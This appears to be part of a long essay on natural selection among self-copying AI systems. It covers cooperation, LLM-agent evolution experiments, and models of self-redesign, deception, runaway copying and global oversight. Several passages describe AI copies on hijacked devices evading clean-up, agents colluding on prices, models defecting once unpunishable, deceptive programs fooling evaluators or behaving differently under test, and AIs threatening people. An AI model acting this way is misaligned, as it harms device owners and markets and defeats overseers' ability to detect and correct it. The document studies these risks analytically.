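Cooperation can spread even if cooperators don't recognise one another, provided they are already concentrated in the same groups. Within a mixed group, free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, leave more copies than cooperators. But a group with many cooperators may grow faster than one with few.

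Suppose two groups each have 100 copies, with 80 cooperators in one and 20 in the other. In a group where a share x cooperates, each free rider leaves 1 + 2x copies and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer.

| | Cooperators | Free riders | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Group A, after | 192 | 52 | 78.7% |
| Group B, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Group B, after | 24 | 112 | 17.6% |
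| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 216 | 164 | 56.8% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because group A, where most of them are, grows much faster. Hamilton's rule gives the same result. The average cooperator is in a group with 68% cooperators and the average free rider is in one with 32%, so r is the difference, 0.36. With b = 2 and c = 0.2, rb is 0.72, well above c.

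The gain is temporary if the groups stay separate. The cooperators' overall share peaks at 70% after five rounds, by which time nearly all copies are in group A. Their overall share then falls because they are declining within group A. Cooperators are a minority again after 16 rounds and eventually almost disappear.

Cooperation lasts only if new groups keep forming in which cooperators are concentrated. Dividing the population at random into small groups can do this, because their shares of cooperators will differ by chance, whereas two large groups would have nearly the same share. A group descended from a single cooperator, such as one copy that enters a new network, starts with no free riders. Cooperators can also become concentrated by choosing one another as partners.

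*From Genes to Weights* (2026), a blog post, gives a rule of thumb from biology for groups of size n when there are m groups:

b/c > 1 + n/m

If 512 copies form 128 groups of four, the benefit of cooperating has to be only 1.03 times the cost for cooperation to spread, compared with nine times if they form eight groups of 64. These thresholds come from a model in which groups split when they are full and replace other groups, so they will differ for other kinds of group.

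### Evolving populations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early test with models that are now well out of date. Twelve agents using the same model started with 10 units each and met in random pairs, never twice with the same partner. One agent in each pair chose how much to give, and the other received twice that amount. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

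Agents could see some of their partners' recent behaviour, so reputation could support cooperation. In the simplest theory, giving only to those with a good record withstands free riders if the recipient's gain, multiplied by the chance of knowing the recipient's record, exceeds the giver's loss. Here the recipient gained twice what the giver lost, so agents needed to know the record more than half the time. Even then, agents that give to everyone do equally well while there are no free riders, and if these agents become common, free riders can exploit them.

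Cooperation took hold in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents in those three runs gave away an average of at least 50% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Average resources fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, although every agent in a run had identical weights. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then collapsed.

The rise may have happened because rewriting made strategies more generous, rather than because of selection. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read.

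*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and added the missing control, in which agents were removed and copied at random. Its agents did arithmetic and did not cooperate. Each market had 20 agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions that the model had rewritten from those of a profitable agent. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in markets with fines for wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in markets that charged for each token of output and had no fine for mistakes. In the control, it drifted from 38% to 67%. That drift was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to show why experiments on cooperation need such a control.

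Most later work on cooperation uses fixed strategies. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated a 2025 experiment with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. In this game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In simulated populations of 12, higher-scoring strategies left more copies until one attitude had taken over.

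Each model wrote its strategies under three kinds of prompt, making 12 combinations of model and prompt. When the three attitudes started equal, cooperative strategies won most often in ten combinations, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of moves went wrong at random, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of runs. They would have won 67% by chance, so even then selection did not consistently favour them. The mistakes mainly removed the cooperators' advantage, presumably because an accidental defection can set off retaliation.

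Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The agents repeatedly formed new groups of either 4 or 64, and users tended to imitate those whose agents earned more. The results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, were:

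| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%). Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably explains the better results in small groups, since some groups of four consist entirely of collective agents. But a contributor also gives up less in a small group. In the common-fund game, the fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the members, so a contributor gets back half of what they put in in a group of four and 3% in a group of 64.

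Identical copies of a model can all stop cooperating at the same time. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept the group size at six and varied the size of the population. Each player had 40 units, and the group had ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. If the group failed, a disaster could destroy all the players' savings. Six copies of Qwen3-235B missed the target in 98% of games because they contributed steadily for nine rounds and then nearly all of them contributed nothing in the last.

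The researchers also let different models play together, and used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated those that earned more. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least always does better than the rest of the group. When the risk of disaster was 90%, groups selected in this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share, spread most at moderate and high risk. This result changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the models.

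Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents' prompts evolved. Selection of individual agents led to defection, while selection of whole groups kept the prompts cooperative.

### How close this is to selection among self-copying AIs

These experiments satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but each generation inherits a strategy, a set of instructions or a choice of model, and the weights never change. This is fairly close to the copying of agent files, but less close to the spread of models that people retrain.

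In the simulated populations, the researchers also decided that points would lead to copies, and they kept the number of agents fixed. Twelve generous agents could therefore become far richer than twelve selfish ones, but not more numerous. Among self-copying AIs, extra income could pay for extra copies, so cooperative groups might grow at the expense of others, as group A did. These groups could also consist of close relatives. In eight of the ten token-charging markets that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

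*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five language models with an evolutionary simulation. As payoffs grew, the models became more cooperative, but defection became more common in the simulation. A model's current behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how its descendants would behave after many rounds of selection.

### When reliability spreads

Reliability towards partners spreads if it brings in enough repeat business. Suppose AIs trade with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and a partner who has been cheated never cooperates again. Over an average of ten exchanges with a partner, a reliable AI earns 3 points each time, or 30 in all. A cheat earns 5 points in the first exchange and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in all, so it would have to trade more than twice as fast to keep up. If partners meet only twice on average, both AIs earn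 6 points. If every partner is a stranger who can't learn about the AI's past, the cheat earns 5 points per exchange and the reliable AI earns 3.

Some current models already behave differently when they will not meet a partner again. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once. Models also vary enough in how often they cooperate for selection to act on the differences. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models in Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

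Selection for better problem-solving won't necessarily make AIs more reliable. In the experiments in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. Reasoning may help a model work out that it can gain by free riding. But that skill is a disadvantage if whole groups compete, and a slower group whose members keep their agreements could outgrow a faster one whose members don't.

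Copies can cooperate with one another without cooperating with people. Hamilton's rule includes only the copies that the helper loses and the recipient gains, not the effects on anyone else. If copies on hijacked devices warn one another when a clean-up begins, and the warnings save more copies than they expose, this behavior will spread even though it harms the devices' owners. Vallinder and Hughes give a commercial example, in which AI agents that represent different firms collude to manipulate prices.

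People benefit from AIs' reliability when an AI needs their future business, computers or approval, and when they can find out that it has cheated them. Affonso reports that the newest Google models kept cooperating in repeated games until they could no longer be punished, and then always defected. If people lost the ability to withhold anything AIs need, an AI would no longer gain extra copies by being honest with them, even if AIs still had good reason to be honest with one another.

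## AIs that design their successors or protect their goals

Selection acts on differences that copies inherit. AI systems might interfere with this by redesigning their successors so thoroughly that little is inherited, or by protecting their goals so well that the goals never change. Either could undermine premise 5, that nothing stops selection from continuing.

### A tree of programs

Harris's model is for AIs that redesign their successors, so a program might produce something quite unlike itself. A lineage is also very unlikely to arrive at the same program twice, because there are so many possible programs (the number that fit in a terabyte has over two trillion digits).

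Harris arranges programs in a tree that branches forever from a single root. Each program proposes various successors with fixed probabilities. People decide how much computing power a program's successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness. A program with fitness 1.5 leaves successors with a total of 1.5 units of computing power for every unit of its own.

If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is

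g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is its long-run growth factor per generation. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2. It would eventually be outnumbered by a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2, even though its own fitness averages 2.5 over time.

A program with low fitness can still end up with the larger lineage if it designs good successors. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1.1, while program B has fitness 0.5 but all its descendants have fitness 1.3. B's lineage is larger from the tenth generation on, and A's share eventually becomes negligible. In this model, skill at designing successors matters more than how well a system does its work, which is the subject of Premise 3.

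The exponent can fall from a program to its successor but never rise, because whatever the successor's descendants achieve also counts towards the original program's lineage. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The root has fitness 1. The first step changes fitness by ½, the next by ¼, the next by ⅛ and so on, so fitness always stays between 0 and 2. After two steps there are four possible programs:

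| Steps from the root | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 1.75 | 2 |
| Up, down | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Down, up | 0.75 | 1 |
| Down, down | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In this tree, a program's exponent equals the upper limit on its descendants' fitness. A downward step permanently lowers that limit, so every lineage that takes one eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Descendants of the root's fitter successor make up 75% of the population after two generations and 90% after three. Average fitness approaches 2, but no program reaches it.

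### When fitness rises

Fitness rises in that tree because a fitter successor is always available. If each program had only one possible successor, and each successor was worse than the last, fitness would fall towards zero. Selection couldn't prevent this, because there would be no alternatives. Harris concedes that it seems odd for a self-designing AI to make its successors worse, but notes that a temporary decline could be necessary for later success.

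One safeguard is to keep the old version. In what Harris calls η-locking, every program has at least some minimum chance, η (eta), of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. He proves that if η-locking holds and there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, average fitness approaches that limit and nearly all programs end up close to it.

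For example, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. An unlocked program leaves at most 2 units of successors, and at least a tenth of those are locked, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies of a program with fitness 1.9 grow by a factor of 1.9, so they overtake all the unlocked programs. Locked copies of any fitter program then overtake them.

So when fitness reaches its maximum, almost all the programs in the population have stopped redesigning themselves. Selection then has little effect, because the remaining differences in fitness are tiny.

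Even if programs have a good chance of producing a successor as fit as themselves, that successor's own successors may be worse unless some copies are locked. Harris shows that average fitness can then go up and down forever.

Developers can easily keep an exact copy of a model, but they can't guarantee that its fitness will stay the same when conditions change.

Harris shows that if fitness has no upper limit, average fitness still reaches ever higher values, but most programs may be useless. Each new design could be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors make up most of the population, even if most of those successors don't work. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of programs could be failures at any given time.

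### Capability and deception

Harris also considers programs that gain fitness both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that fitness is the sum of the two contributions and that the traits evolve independently. With η-locking and a limit on fitness, both traits approach their highest reachable values.

Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.5 to fitness and deception up to 0.3. A program reaches the maximum of 1.8 only if it is as capable and as deceptive as possible. If they start in equal numbers, a lineage with a fitness of 1.8 outnumbers an equally capable honest one by about 95 to 1 after 25 generations. People who monitored only capability would see nothing wrong, because capability would be as high as it could be.

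Punishment can reverse this result. The honest lineage wins if evaluators catch more than one in six of the deceptive programs in each generation and give the caught programs' successors no computing power. But deceptive programs that evaluators rarely catch would still spread.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs might still find ways to score well without doing what people want, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. This is sensible where such tasks exist, but it wouldn't prevent all misleading behaviour. Some of the 32-byte programs in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues evolved to behave differently when tested, even though the tests involved no human judgement.

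High average fitness doesn't rule out disaster either. Harris points out that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a small chance of such a program may outweigh the benefits of all the others. A falling share of dangerous programs can also be misleading, because if the share halves every generation while the population doubles, the number of dangerous programs stays the same.

Programs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they can't change how they design successors when rivals appear. A real AI might notice which designs people reward and build its successors to match. AI developers also already merge programs and reuse parts of older ones, but the model doesn't allow for either.

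In the model, people control the computing power throughout, so it can't show whether they would lose that control. It shows where selection leads if they keep allocating computing power, so it assumes premise 5.

### Machines that build machines

Jeffrey Ely and Szentes give AIs more direct influence over which AIs spread. In their model economy, each firm runs one machine, made up of hardware and an AI that controls it. The firm decides how much electricity to buy from a fixed total supply. The AI then divides the machine's output between new machines, which carry copies of the same AI, and goods for people to consume. Machines wear out after one period, so an efficient AI builds exactly one replacement and uses the rest of the output for consumer goods.

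Suppose a software error creates an AI that builds slightly more than one machine. If buyers can see exactly which AI each machine contains, machines with the faulty AI can sell for nothing. Firms that own one then lose money by giving it enough electricity to build extra copies, so it doesn't spread. But if all machines sell for the same price, firms don't care whether their machines build machines or consumer goods, and the faulty AI spreads even though everyone can identify it.

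If buyers can't tell AIs apart, machines with the faulty AI get as much electricity as the others and leave more copies. The only stable outcome is then an economy where machines build only machines and people have nothing to consume.

Ely and Szentes's main result is that the same outcome is the only stable one even when buyers have very good, but imperfect, information. Suppose buyers measure how many machines each machine has built, with an error that is never more than 0.05. An efficient machine builds one, so they know something is wrong if a reading is above 1.05. Suppose they then scrap everything that machine has built. If errors become steadily rarer towards the 0.05 limit, faulty machines fare as follows:

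| Extra machines built | Chance of a reading above 1.05 | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | −47.5% |
| 1% | 2% | −1.0% |
| 0.25% | 0.125% | +0.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | +0.08% |

Buyers easily eliminate the AIs that take the most extra machines, but AIs that take only a few spread. Taking fewer extra machines reduces the chance of detection much more than it reduces the advantage in copying.

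Ely and Szentes show which outcomes are stable, but not how quickly an economy would reach them. In the example, an AI that builds 0.25% too many machines would take about 11,000 generations to go from one in a million machines to matching the number of efficient ones. If buyers halved their measurement errors, the fastest-growing faulty AI would take about four times as long. These delays would be reassuring if each generation took a year, but software that copied itself every hour would get through 11,000 generations in 15 months.

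The result also requires measurement errors to become gradually less likely as they get larger. If all errors up to 0.05 were equally likely, an AI that built 0.25% too many machines would be detected one time in 40. Buyers could then eliminate it by scrapping what it built.

In the model, people control the electricity, which is optimistic, but they can't correct an AI's code and no regulator can order a recall, which is pessimistic. The model supports premise 5, because every firm acts sensibly on what it knows and nobody chooses the overall result. But it counts against premise 3, because the faulty AI is no faster or more accurate than the efficient one and spreads only by using more of its output to copy itself.

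### Copying a pure replicator's strategy

Selection acts on behaviour, and AIs with different aims can behave alike for a long time. Selection therefore won't necessarily eliminate every AI that aims at something besides making copies, even though pursuing other aims can use resources that could have gone into making more copies.

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can send out the same kind of self-copying probes and create happy people only after the probes have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

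The probes must carry instructions for what to do at the end, but these add very little mass to the navigation data and machinery that any probe needs. Shulman estimates that the extra mass might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make a far bigger difference.

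Even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition will end. Shulman also expects the probes to keep their original aim, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors.

The Eudaimonians would have to be very patient. One commenter on Shulman's post says this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replies that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

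Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies similar reasoning to competition between people and AIs whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much influence. Their influence must be flexible, meaning they can use it for whatever they later decide they want. For example, if an AI would build factories and save the profits, people with equally capable AI assistants could do the same.

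Christiano explains in the comments that he was assuming this for the sake of argument, and his post discusses many ways it could fail.

### Aims that cannot wait

The Eudaimonians can postpone creating happy lives because they value those lives just as much if they begin later. But an AI that aims to keep today's people alive has to leave them food, air and land from the start.

How much spending on an aim slows an AI lineage's growth depends on whether that spending grows with the lineage's resources. Suppose two lineages each start with 100 units of resources and double them every round, and one puts everything into growth. If the other has to spend 5 units a round on its aim, it will always have at least 95% as much as its rival, because 5 units soon becomes a trivial share of its resources. If it has to spend 5% of its resources each round, it will have only 36% as much after 20 rounds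 and 0.6% after 100.

Keeping a fixed number of people alive is like the constant payment of 5 units. Refusing to break into computers is more like the 5% payment, because the lineage gives up opportunities at every stage of its growth. Selection could therefore act much more strongly against honesty and respect for property than against an aim such as preserving humanity.

The length of the competition also matters. If it ended after 20 rounds, the lineage that spent 5% each round would still own 26% of everything. On Earth, competition doesn't have to end once all the resources are claimed, since AIs can still take them from one another.

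Another commenter on Shulman's post raises this problem, suggesting that defending star systems against attackers might use up the resources meant for happy lives. The reply is that stars are far apart, and that a civilisation could at least use its resources quickly. AIs on the same network have no such distances to protect them. A lineage that stopped competing in order to pursue its aim would need secure property or enough spare resources to defend itself.

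### Unequal starting positions

Even a lineage that copies a rival's strategy perfectly only keeps its share of resources. If it starts with 1%, it ends with 1%, or possibly less if larger populations grow faster per copy.

People could also start with most of the resources but use few of them to compete. Suppose people own 90% of everything but devote only a tenth of that to influencing the distant future, while AIs devote all of their 10%. The AIs would then put in 10 units to people's 9 and end up with about 53% of the long-run influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied in the comments that people could still lose much of the universe's potential value this way. Both are right, because the AIs' advantage need not grow but may never disappear.

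People can't copy every strategy an AI might use. An AI could threaten to kill people, and they may be unable to make an equally serious threat because the AI is less fragile. They may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to use it. Wei Dai argues that an AI assistant that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than an AI that simply pursues its goals as effectively as it can. Christiano replies that users needn't choose the strategy themselves, because they could ask an assistant to gain flexible influence for them and make sure that they stay in control of it. That would help only people with a trustworthy assistant, and Christiano worries that some people will hand their resources to an untrustworthy one because it seems like a good idea at the time.

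### Keeping a goal through many redesigns

An AI can copy its files exactly, but when it redesigns its successors, it has to carry its goals over into a new system. Suppose each redesign has a 1% chance of losing the instruction to stop spreading and pursue the original aim. After 300 redesigns, only about 5% of lineages would still have the instruction.

This loss would happen even if AIs with the instruction copied themselves just as fast as those without it. The instruction has no effect on their behaviour while they are spreading, so selection neither removes nor preserves it. Spiegelman's RNA molecules lost their unused genes faster than this because shorter molecules copied more quickly.

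The AIs in a lineage could check every successor against the original instructions. This is easy if the goal is a text file that each successor reads, though a new model may interpret the same words differently. It is much harder if the goal is only a tendency produced by training and spread across billions of weights, because a checksum can't show whether two different models have the same goal.

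Locked copies would protect the goal, but they would also stop improving. If rivals keep finding better designs, a lineage has to choose between preserving its goal and keeping up. It could use locked copies only to test each new design and reject those whose goals have changed. But the locked copies would become less and less capable compared with the systems they test.

A few failures could be enough to restart selection. Suppose one system in a million loses its instruction to stop competing. When the others turn to their original aims, that system keeps copying itself, and the number of its descendants grows by 10% relative to the rest every round. Unless something stopped them, they would be as numerous as all the others combined after about 145 rounds.

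### One coordinating authority

*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes dystopian scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Bostrom uses these scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, not to predict what will happen. He argues that the evidence supports a more agnostic view.

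He argues that if uncontrolled evolution leads to such scenarios by default, people could avoid long-term disaster only by taking control of their own evolution. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government or any other arrangement that reliably settles the most important questions.

Bostrom's remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes the fitness function, which determines how many descendants each kind of intelligent being leaves. A singleton could carry out such a policy without preventing all copying. For example, it could remove enough copies of a fast-spreading variant to cancel its advantage. Taxes on copying, or subsidies for AIs that spend their income on things people value, could have the same effect. In terms of the Price equation, the policy would reduce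 the covariance between fitness and the unwanted trait to zero, or make it negative.

The policy has to be global because copies can move. If one country allowed unlimited copying, the fastest copiers could multiply there and then use their wealth or force in other countries. The authority would therefore need to know what was running on nearly every powerful computer and be able to shut it down. It could catch some violations late, as long as it removed forbidden copies faster than they multiplied.

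Such control could be demanding. In *Biting Evolution Bullets*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps the personalities of colonists spreading out from Earth nearly the same for a million years. Every colonist has to work hard to prevent wider variation. An authority that controlled only the copying of AIs could allow more variety, but it would have to suppress any variation that helped AIs escape its control.

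A single authority could also make mistakes that no rival would correct. If it misjudged which AIs were harmful, it could eliminate useful ones everywhere. If a small group took it over, that group would decide which AIs, and perhaps which people, survived. The authority might also need AIs to monitor other AIs, and would then have to choose and replace its monitors without selecting for ones that deceived it.

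An authority that restricted competition among AIs would also have to last. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving a century is about 37%. After a collapse, any AIs that could still copy themselves would be free to compete again, including forbidden variants that someone had stored.
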